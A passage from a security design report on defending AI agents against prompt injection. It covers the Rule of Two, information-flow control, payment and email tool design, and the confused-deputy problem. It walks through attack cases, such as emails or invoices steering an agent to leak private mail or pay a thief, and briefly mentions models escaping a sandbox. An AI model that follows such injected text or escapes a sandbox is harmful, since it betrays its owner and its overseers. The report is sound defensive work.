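It does stop some useful links. OpenAI's example is a car search that includes the user's city, which helps the search but tells the site where the user lives. Sites can also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm all their links, according to an OpenAI help page.

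Small leaks remain possible. If an attacker has 1,000 pages in the crawler's records, the agent's choice of page can reveal a three-digit number, and more visits reveal more. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, suggests making this harder by stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. The researcher also warns that developers may forget to apply the check everywhere, as happened when an earlier version was missing from OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps. Safe Url checks only for data leaking out through the address, so a page that passes may still contain a prompt injection.

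### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker way than a full inventory to spot the most dangerous designs. It lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. One tool can supply all three. For example, GitHub's official connector for agents could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, read the owner's private projects, and publish proposed changes where strangers could see them.

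The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, widens the third property to cover such actions. It recommends that, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

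- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context, so an assistant could have all three properties over a day, as long as no single session combines them. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and needs at least some supervision, such as a person's approval.

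Meta's example is an Email-Bot much like the assistant in this report. A spam message tells it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Meta gives three configurations that would prevent this:

| Configuration | How the Email-Bot works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| [BC], no untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker takes over a friend's account |
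| [AC], nothing sensitive | It runs in a test environment without private data | Little, but it can't help with the owner's real mail |
| [AB], no free communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The person approves a bad draft, or a summary misleads the owner |

For a working email assistant, the choice is really between [BC] and [AB].

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. An agent could start in [AC], research a topic on the open web, and then switch to internal documents, but only after the harness has disabled communication. The harness must not turn communication back on, because the web pages are still in the context and an instruction in one of them could make the agent send the internal documents out. Since [C] also covers changes of state, the harness should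 disable writes to the internal systems as well, or the same instruction could make the agent alter the documents.

Memory complicates the session condition. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an annotated copy of Meta's post, raises the question of whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state. A design review should count internal state, at least when that state outlasts the session, because a new session that loads saved notes doesn't start fresh if untrusted text influenced them.

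### Testing the rule

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including [A] with [C]. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) points out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An [AC] agent can act freely only where nothing important depends on it, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

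Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes [B] and [C] hard to separate. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts on a company's social media account. It can't access private data, so a team might classify it as [AC] and approve it. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. The same is true of almost any action that could do serious harm. For an agent that takes such actions, the rule therefore amounts to keeping untrusted text out or putting a check on the action.

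A team of agents can also break the rule even when each agent satisfies it. Each of Alhindi's five agents has at most two of the properties. To check the team, Alhindi drew an arrow from each agent to every agent that can read its text, including through a shared ledger. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both follow the arrows to the same agent, and that agent can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents met this condition. A reviewer can draw this graph by hand for a small team, and researchers are automating the search for such paths.

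Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, "not a substitute" for it. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job needs. An [AB] assistant that summarises mail satisfies the rule even if it can also read payroll data it never needs. A [BC] coding agent with no untrusted input can still wipe a production database by mistake. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

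The rule is still worth using. A product manager can apply it to a diagram in a few minutes, before anyone has written the code, and the answer doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Defences that try to recognise attacks can fail against a more skilled attacker. Willison describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Models have improved since 2025, but the study is a good reason not to rely on a filter instead of removing one of the properties.

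Developers on Google's Chromium browser project have followed a similar rule since 2019. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, their code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version works best as a first test to identify designs that need to change. The inventory is still necessary for a design that passes.

### Cutting or weakening a sink

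Removing an unneeded tool is the most reliable change. Alhindi tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office and banking tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the data. With every function available, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 48% of cases. When the operating system let the agent call only the functions its task needed, the rate fell to 7%. With no attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks instead of 68%, though this difference could be due to chance. The test was a best case, because Alhindi took the list of needed functions from the benchmark's own solutions. A real team has to guess them in advance and would probably allow more.

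Every attack that still worked used a function that the task needed. In about half of them, an agent that had to be able to pay a bill paid the attacker. The team can't remove a function that the task needs, so it has to weaken the sink by restricting the values in the call or by using one of the methods below.

An assistant keeps most of its usefulness if it drafts replies and leaves the owner to send them. *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts an unsent draft one risk tier below an email to an outsider, because the owner can simply delete it. The protection depends on how carefully the owner reads the draft before sending it.

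A sandbox limits what the agent's code can touch, and works well for coding and data analysis. McKerchar notes that sandboxing is often optional and doesn't restrict access the agent legitimately has. An agent with a password and internet access can leak the password from inside a sandbox. Sandboxes also have flaws. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through the software meant to be its only controlled exit.

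Caps work for harms that add up, such as refunds or bulk mail, but they have to apply to the total as well as to each action. If an agent can pay up to £200 at a time and make 100 payments an hour, it can lose £20,000 in an hour, so a daily limit of £500 protects the company far better than the £200 limit alone. A cap does much less for secrets, since one short email can contain a password.

Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it. The harness might show each outgoing message to the owner and wait ten minutes before sending it. This helps during working hours but hardly at all at night, unless the harness holds overnight messages until the owner is back.

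The value of an undo depends on how much it restores. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, scores different kinds of undo from 0 to 1. An exact reversal gets its full weight w, and a remedy that loses a fraction l of the value gets w(1 − l). If w is 1, cancelling a booking with a 20% fee scores 0.8. An action that can be reversed only under some condition, such as within 24 hours, keeps its full score while the condition holds and then drops to 0. Effects outside the system score 0 from the start.

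Teams can sometimes make an action reversible. Deleting a file is irreversible in Owiredu-Ashley's test only because the simulated drive has no way to restore it, and many real services keep old versions. This protection works only if the agent can't delete those versions; otherwise an attacker will have it delete both the file and its old versions. Teams can't undo a leaked email because the recipient has already read it, so protection for the assistant's new `send_email` tool has to take effect before the message leaves.

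## Can something the agent reads change a destination or an amount?

An accounts assistant needs its `pay` tool to pay suppliers, so its team has to control the values that go into the tool. If the agent copies the account number from a PDF that arrived by email, whoever made the PDF decides where the money goes.

A PDF invoice can redirect a payment without containing a prompt injection. In invoice fraud, which is older than AI agents, a criminal sends an ordinary-looking invoice with their own bank details on it. An agent that reads this invoice correctly and does exactly what its owner asked will pay the criminal, so even a model that resisted every injection would be vulnerable.

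The review therefore has to look at each field, or separate value, in the tool call. Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at £85 each from a supplier called Marlow, and the owner later tells the agent to pay Marlow's invoice. The total should be £4,080 (£3,400 plus 20% tax). For each field, the reviewer asks where the agent gets the value, who could have written it there, and whether a better source exists.

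| Field | Where a simple agent gets it | Who could have written it | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The owner's request | The owner | The same |
| Bank account | The PDF | Anyone who can email the company | The company's supplier record |
| Amount | The PDF | Anyone who can email the company | The order: quantity times agreed price, plus tax |
| Currency | The PDF | Anyone who can email the company | The supplier record |
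| Payment date | The PDF | Anyone who can email the company | The agreed payment terms |
| Reference | The PDF | Anyone who can email the company | The PDF, but only text in the format of an invoice number |

Payment fields that seem minor also matter. A limit of 5,000 offers little protection if the invoice also sets the currency. The payment reference can carry data out of the company. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe an attack that hides private information in the memo of a $0 transfer.

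It is also easy to be wrong about who wrote a value. In a test case from *PROVISO* (2026), the user asked for an extra payment to Spotify after a 10% price rise. The subject line of a transaction contained a different account number and an instruction to change a scheduled payment. The agent proposed that change, and a guard model (a second model that checks tool calls) allowed it. A bank's records are reliable about amounts and dates, but whoever makes a transfer usually writes its subject line.

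### How an email can steer a payment

Text from an outsider can supply a value directly, as when the account number comes from a PDF. It can also determine which of the company's permitted values the agent uses, or cause a payment that nobody asked for. These need different safeguards, and teams often have only a list of approved accounts, which addresses the first case.

The list stops the thief's invoice, because the harness blocks payments to any account that isn't on it. But suppose the company has 200 approved suppliers, and one of them emails to say that it has taken over Marlow's billing. The payment goes through because that supplier's account is on the list, even though being on the list doesn't mean the company owes it this money.

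An email can also cause a payment the owner didn't request, even when every value in the payment is correct. Suppose the owner asks how much the company owes Marlow, and the agent opens the invoice and finds an instruction to pay immediately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The invoice is good evidence of what Marlow wants, but it isn't evidence that the owner wants to pay today.

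Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, turns a company's written policy into rules that ordinary code applies to every tool call. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the main rule allowed transfers only to people the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the rules and in none with them, although the agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the runs with the rules.

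In 8 of the 288 protected runs, however, the agent made an injected payment to somebody already in the history, typically a friend of the user. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of simulated money. Most of that was four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. The attacker gained nothing in these runs because the payees were innocent, but a real attacker could get into the history first by selling the company something small. Yu and colleagues suggest that closing the gap needs a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested one.

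Deriving the rules from the owner's request doesn't solve this either. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, which has a model write a new policy for each task, and attacks still succeeded in 16 of 288 runs. Twelve of those came from two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request contains an account number, so a policy based on it has nothing to compare the attacker's number with.

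This table shows what each safeguard would do for the Marlow payment:

| Safeguard | Invoice supplies a thief's account | Email picks the wrong approved supplier | Email causes a payment nobody requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the account number is valid | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Allow only approved accounts | Stops it | No protection | No protection |
| Look up the account of the supplier the owner named | Stops it | Stops it | No protection |
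| Require a matching unpaid order | No protection | Stops it unless that supplier has a matching order too | The email can only bring forward a real debt |
| Cap the amount | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Require trusted sources for the values and for the decision to pay | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

The option in the last row gives the most protection but also blocks the most legitimate work. To apply it, the software has to track where an outsider's text has influenced a run.

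### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and derives the label of any result from the labels of its inputs. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, a result is trusted only if all its inputs are. If an agent multiplies a quantity from the company's order by a price from an emailed invoice, the product is untrusted because the price is.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version, in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data. When data is combined, the result's label is the union of the inputs' labels. If staff wrote the quantity and the supplier wrote the price, the label of the total is {staff, supplier}. Software applies the same reasoning as in the invoice table at every step. Secrecy labels list who may read the data and combine by intersection,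 like the lists of permitted sinks in *ChainCaps*.

The difficulty is the model. After it has read one untrusted email, anything it outputs might depend on that email, so the rule makes all its later output untrusted. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. With a policy that requires a trusted destination, it would handle the Marlow invoice like this:

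1. The owner's request enters the main model's context, which has the label T.
2. The main model asks for Marlow's email. The body is U, so the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context remains T.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the account number in that variable. The software puts the answer in a new variable with the label U.
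4. The main model proposes a payment to the account in the new variable. The software fills in the number, which keeps its U label.
5. The software checks the call against the policy and refuses it, because the destination is untrusted.

If the account had come from the supplier record, the payment could have gone ahead, even if the payment reference came from the PDF. Policies can treat each field differently. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose text may draw on a web search.

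Sometimes the main model can't choose its next step without learning something about the hidden text. FIDES can then restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and a policy may accept that answer even though it is untrusted. A single yes or no is very unlikely to work as a prompt injection, but it can still do harm if it answers the wrong question. Choosing one of 200 suppliers takes less than 8 bits of information (log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6), yet that choice can send a payment to the wrong supplier. A reviewer should check what the answer decides as well as how short it is.

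CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has a model write the whole plan before any model reads the email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in code. For the invoice, the plan might be:

```
email = get_latest_email("Marlow")
account = ask_isolated_model("Find the bank account", email)
pay(account, amount)
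```

The model that writes this program sees only the owner's request. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks which values each variable came from. `account` is untrusted because it comes from `email`, which is untrusted. When the interpreter reaches `pay`, it applies that tool's policy. If the policy requires a trusted account, the interpreter stops or asks the owner. The email can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before the isolated model reads the email, but it can change the value of `account`. An earlier design by Willison used the two models without the tracking, and the CaMeL paper shows that a malicious note could make such an agent send the right document to the wrong address.

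Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program before it runs. One of their rules covers exactly the two fields at issue here:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule forbids any path on which the program sends money with an untrusted recipient or amount. If the checker finds such a path, it returns the path to the model, which can try to write a better plan. For the invoice, a better plan would look up the account in the supplier record. Checking the plan before it runs saves the time and tool calls that the agent would otherwise use before being refused at the last step.

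A value also has to keep its label when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to preserve the label in that handoff.

### Results on AgentDojo

In the 2025 tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with them on. Hiding the text stopped most of the injections, but the checks were needed to stop the rest.

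These results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about attacks. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation because the newest models resist its standard injections even without a defence.

The drop in completed tasks is more relevant today. An ordinary agent without policy checks completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 52.5%. Some of the drop occurred because GPT-4o often confused the variables. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

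CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, which cover all kinds of office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Yu and colleagues. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) puts CaMeL at 37.5% on the banking tasks with policies on. It also presents a newer design that roughly doubles this figure and withstood attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. The banking figures are more relevant to a team that wants an agent to make payments.

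*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) argues that AgentDojo's requests are unrealistic because they leave every sensitive value to a file, whereas a real user would often give the account number and leave only the amount to the file. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a whole, but "pay the attached invoice" is a very ordinary request for an accounts assistant, and it leaves both the account number and the amount to the file.

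### When everything becomes untrusted

A system that labels too much as untrusted can leave an agent unable to complete most of its tasks. Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent without hiding any text. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks, because once the agent had read something untrusted, the checks blocked most of what it needed to do. A team with this problem will be tempted to label the whole inbox trusted, which makes the agent work again but removes the protection.

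Labelling each field separately works better. A mail server can often authenticate an email's sender address, and the system itself may have generated the timestamp, so both can be trusted even though the body can't be. An agent can then sort the inbox by date without contaminating its context.

APPA concentrates on what the agent can do after a refusal. Labels in a conversation can only become more restrictive, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because its context isn't trusted enough, reading more data will never fix it. An agent that reacts to a refusal by searching for a better document is therefore wasting its time. APPA's software looks for a way forward among options that the company has registered in advance:

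- An outside authority, which can be a rule in code, a person or another model, approves this exact call once. The approval changes no labels and doesn't carry over to the next call.
- A registered program converts the data into a safer form, for example by removing secrets.
- If the problem is a missing prerequisite, the agent completes that step first.
- A temporary copy of the agent reads the untrusted material, so the main agent's label doesn't change.

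The main agent can set the format of the temporary copy's answer in advance, such as a bounded number or a choice from a list, with no free text. For the invoice, the copy could read the PDF and return an invoice number and a total. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious PDF could still make it return a false number in the right format. The company has to decide whether to trust the number, and for a payment it would be much safer to compare it with the order.

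On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios that includes rules on who may receive what, APPA completed 87–91% of tasks with three recent models, and no attack succeeded. Removing the suggested ways forward cut one model's completion rate to 35.0%, and removing only the temporary copies cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case. This is good evidence that much of the drop in task completion under strict labels comes from leaving the agent stuck after a refusal, and that software can prevent a lot of it.

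Kravchenko and colleagues' comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence, because the policies they wrote for the two FIDES-based setups left out the benchmark's rules on exact recipients. Those setups completed 36–46% of the same tasks and let 26–35% of attacks through.

### Checking origins and destinations at the call

Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, Agent-Sentry doesn't change how the agent works. It asks the agent to report whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A fooled model may misreport, so ordinary code also searches for the value in the untrusted text the agent has read. A classifier compares the pattern of sources with earlier runs and allows or blocks the clear cases. In unclear cases, the software checks whether sensitive values such as account numbers appear in a list from past legitimate runs or come from a source it can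 verify. A language model judges whatever remains. On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

Sequeira and Iqbal discuss a case much like the Marlow invoice. A user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bills.txt`, and the file contains an account number that nobody has used before. The classifier and the list can't distinguish an honest new bill from a fraudulent one. The judge checks where the number appears, and should accept one in the normal part of the bill but reject one that follows a sentence like "use this account instead". Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one, the usual form of invoice fraud. They also exclude requests to "pay the bill" when there are several bills, so their results don't cover an email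 that steers the agent towards the wrong one.

Checking values at the call has a more general limit. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, software that monitors only tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model arrived at a value. If an email leads the model to treat Marlow's new billing company as the right payee, the model may copy that company's account number from the supplier record. The number then comes from a trusted source, even though the email's sender determined which one was used. FIDES and CaMeL can prevent this because the model that chooses the payee never reads the email.

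*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which checks destinations to prevent the disclosure of private records. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, ordinary code reads the destination from the call and classifies it as trusted, blocked or unknown. The code allows trusted destinations and refuses blocked ones. For an unknown destination, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the private records the agent may have drawn on, and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't use it to influence the result.

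The attacks in the study look like normal office work. In one, a stranger shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its section. In another, the stranger lists true and false claims about somebody and asks the agent to delete the mistakes, which reveals that the remaining claims are true. FlowSeal reduced leakage in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5% of private items, and kept leakage between 0 and 3.3% across all the tests. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, only slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed by the best alternative.

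Shim and colleagues did not set out to stop prompt injection or protect payments. FlowSeal doesn't examine what the agent sends to a destination in their trusted group, so a salary file can still go to the wrong trusted colleague. A list of approved accounts has the same weakness.

### Taking the values from a safer place

For a single payment tool, a team can usually get most of the benefit of a labelling system by instead changing the tool so that it no longer accepts the dangerous value. The agent gets `pay_invoice(supplier_id, invoice_number)` instead of `pay(account, amount)`, and ordinary code finds the account in the supplier record, so the agent can't pass an attacker's account number to the tool. Like OpenAI's Safe Url check, this relies on a record that existed before the run began.

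The lookup is safe only if the supplier record is correct. In Alhindi's experiment with the supplier payments team, the attack changed the list of payees to misdirect a later payment. The agent that reads invoices should therefore have no way to edit supplier records, directly or through another agent. When a supplier changes banks, an employee can confirm it by phoning a number the company already has, then update the record. If the account on a new invoice differs from the record, the harness should hold the payment and alert someone, because either the supplier has changed banks or someone is attempting fraud.

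This is less convenient, because the agent can't pay a new supplier until an employee has created a record, which may take a day. NOMOS had the same problem when it blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Blocking the payment was probably right, because the software had no way to distinguish the bill from a forgery.

Code can calculate the expected amount by multiplying the quantity and price in the order and adding tax. The harness can then check the invoice total against that amount instead of treating it as an instruction. If the expected amount is £4,080, an invoice for £4,080 can be paid, but the harness holds one for £4,800. Code should do this calculation because a model with the PDF in its context might accept the PDF's total even if it is wrong. For bills with no fixed price, such as electricity, the harness can accept a range around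 earlier bills, though an attacker who knows the range can stay inside it.

The unpaid balance on the order is a better cap than a round number. Once the company has paid Marlow £4,080, the balance is zero and every further payment fails, however small.

The same approach works for the email assistant. With a `reply(thread_id, body)` tool, code fills in the recipient, so the model can't supply a new address. The code should use the sender's verified address, because whoever sends an email can also set a separate address for replies. If the job requires writing to new addresses, the team can instead ask a person to approve the exact address.

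### Payment credentials for one merchant and one sum

These limits all depend on the company's own software. If an agent holds an ordinary card number, money can still go anywhere when that software has a bug or someone steals the number. Newer payment systems can issue a credential that works only for a particular merchant and amount, and someone outside the company enforces those limits.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how several systems check destinations and amounts. For card payments, the issuer of a restricted token checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, gives agents restricted card credentials of this kind.

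Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties a payment to a specific purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. The merchant first signs a description of the checkout. The user then authorises two signed documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment of a specific amount. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different checkout, the hashes don't match and verification fails. A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the original checkout.

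AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent signs the final mandates. The merchant and the credential provider are supposed to check that the mandates stay within the limits.

These protections apply only after the agent has put the purchase together. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks on it. They conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. An attacker who manipulates the agent while it fills the cart doesn't have to forge anything, because the protocol will correctly sign and enforce the wrong purchase.

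Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. In its most common form, the payer signs a message containing the payee, the amount, a time window and a random number. The program that manages the token enforces the payee, amount and time window, so an outsider who gets hold of the message can't redirect the money or increase the amount.

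The message doesn't identify the order, however. If two orders have the same price, the merchant can't tell from the blockchain which one the payment was for. Anyone who holds the message can also submit it. You et al. sampled 26,653 payments on Base, the main network for x402, and 98.7% were of this kind. Replacing the random number with a hash of the order's terms ties the payment to the order and needs no change to the token. Controlling who can submit the payment usually requires an extra program between payer and merchant. The user's wallet then shows that program as the payee, which makes the payment harder for a person to check.

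Other ways to authorise crypto payments are much looser. With a standard token allowance, the payer names a spender, who can send the money to anyone. An unlimited allowance doesn't restrict the amount either. A reviewer therefore needs to know which kind of authorisation the agent's wallet signs, since two agents that pay with the same token can have very different limits.

Whichever of these credentials is used, the harness should look up Marlow's account and calculate the £4,080 before requesting one for that account and sum. If the agent instead takes the account from a forged PDF and requests a credential for it, the payment system will enforce payment of the forged invoice amount to the thief's account. If the company pays suppliers by a method that can't issue such a credential, its own payment code has to check the account and amount against its records immediately before sending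 the money.

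## Whose authority does the action use?

When the accounts assistant asks the bank to pay Marlow £4,080, the bank checks whether the credential attached to the request allows the payment. It can't check whose idea the payment was. If the credential belongs to the finance manager, the bank will pay whether the request came from the manager, an intern or a sentence in a supplier's email.

Authority means the permissions an action uses and the person or service they belong to. A reviewer has to identify both for every tool, because people with fewer permissions than the agent often send it requests and always supply some of the text it reads.

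### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

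Hardy finds it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the notes was correct at first and became wrong only when the compiler received its extra permission. Making the compiler check file names would not have worked well, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources". It should have used the customer's authority for the notes and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each file.

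Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which authority to use. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy's preferred solution replaces file names with handles that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a handle for the notes, and the compiler has its own handle for the statistics file. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no handle for it, so they can't pass one to the compiler. (Hardy calls these handles capabilities, a much narrower use of the word than in "an agent's capabilities".) UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* gives a version for Unix-like systems, in which a small launcher program opens the notes file and hands the open file to the compiler.

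### The agent as the deputy

The email assistant can fail in the same way:

1. The owner gives the assistant a credential for reading and sending mail from the owner's account.
2. A stranger, who can do neither, sends an email that asks for the profit forecast.
3. The model reads the email and outputs a `send_email` call with the stranger's address.
4. The harness attaches the owner's credential to the call.
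5. The mail server sees that the owner may send mail, and sends it.

Every check passes. The stranger is in the position of Tymshare's customer, and the address does the job of the file name.

The agent is harder to fix than the compiler because it may act on a sentence anywhere in what it reads, whereas Tymshare's customer misused a value that customers were supposed to supply. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. The software around the model therefore has to keep the authorities separate.

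Handles can help with this. The `reply(thread_id, body)` tool is safest if the harness creates the ID for the current run from the thread the owner selected, and rejects all other IDs. If the tool accepts the ID of any thread in the mailbox, the ID is only a name, and text in an email may cause the agent to use a different one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends Hardy's approach for agents generally.

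It isn't always clear whose authority an instruction should have. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who tells an agent to read their email and do the tasks in it. If a colleague's email asks for access to the budget folder, the owner has in a sense approved the request without seeing it. Adam and colleagues suggest tools could record where each instruction came from, including instructions an agent saves to memory, but they have not built this.

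### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose the finance manager can make payments and read the payroll, an intern can only read invoices, and both use the accounts assistant. The team could let the assistant act with the permissions of whoever is using it, give it a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or issue it a delegated credential limited to both the user and the task.

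Let P be the set of things the user may do, S what the service account may do, and T what the task needs.

| Arrangement | What someone can do through the agent | For the intern and the manager | What the bank's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's permissions | P | The intern can't pay, but an injection in the manager's run can reach the payroll | Usually the user, as if they had made the payment themselves |
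| Service account | S | If the account can pay, so can the intern | The agent, but not who asked |
| Delegated credential | P ∩ T | The intern can't pay, and the manager's run can pay Marlow but can't read the payroll | Both the user and the agent, if the credential names both |

Service accounts are popular because they are easy to set up. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, writes that developers often give them far more access than the task requires, because this is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. Some teams then have the harness check each user's permissions before it uses the account. That can work, but one missing check gives the user the agent's full authority, which is the same weakness as having Tymshare's compiler check file names.

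A service account is reasonable when everyone who can influence the agent is already allowed to do everything the account can do. For example, an agent that tells the public a shop's opening hours can have its own account if that account can read only the opening hours. Overnight jobs may also need a service account because no user is present, but then the people whose text the agent reads count as its users.

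An investigator can't tell from the bank's log why the agent made a payment, even if the log names both the user and the agent. RK recommends that teams also record what the agent read, which tools it called and what values it passed to them. Without a record of what the agent read, the investigator may see that the manager's assistant paid a thief but never find the email that caused it.

A delegated credential limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't prevent the deputy from being confused. An injection can still misuse any permission in P ∩ T, so T should be small, and the harness should fix T before the agent reads any text from outsiders. If the model can choose its own permissions after reading an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice can influence the choice.

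### How a delegated credential works

Most delegated credentials today are access tokens issued under OAuth, a family of standards that let one program act for a user at another without having the user's password. A token for the Marlow payment could contain:

- the user, who is the finance manager, and the program acting for them, which is the accounts assistant
- the scope, meaning the kinds of action it permits, such as making payments
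- the audience, meaning the service that should accept it, in this case the payments service
- an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away, which also limits how long a stolen token is useful.

Scopes are often too broad for a single task. AuthZed, a company that sells permission software, says a scope describes what an agent may do in theory but doesn't determine which individual resources it can access. A scope for making payments may cover every supplier, and a scope for reading mail usually covers the whole mailbox. So either the service has to check whether this user may pay this supplier, or the team needs a more specific credential, such as one limited to a single merchant and amount.

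A tool often has to call another service to do its job. Suppose the assistant calls an invoice tool, which then has to call the payments service. Token exchange lets it do so safely:

1. The assistant sends the invoice tool a token whose audience is the invoice tool.
2. The tool checks the audience and presents the token to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens.
3. The authorisation server decides whether the tool may act for the manager at the payments service. If so, it issues a new token with that audience and, ideally, a narrower scope.
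4. The payments service checks the new token and makes the payment.

The invoice tool could simply forward the token it received, a shortcut called token passthrough. This works only if the payments service accepts tokens that weren't issued for it. Anyone who runs or breaks into the invoice tool can then use the manager's token to make payments directly, bypassing any limits or logging that the tool applies. The payments service will also accept tokens issued for other apps. If the manager once signed in to a dishonest calendar app through the same authorisation server, the app's developer could try the calendar token on the payments service.

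*ADR-005*, a design record for software that connects agents to the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, documents the decision to remove token passthrough entirely. The developers accepted changes that would break existing installations. The new design supports either token exchange or a token with several named audiences. Token exchange is safer, because any service that receives a shared token can use it to access the others.

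### The Model Context Protocol's rules

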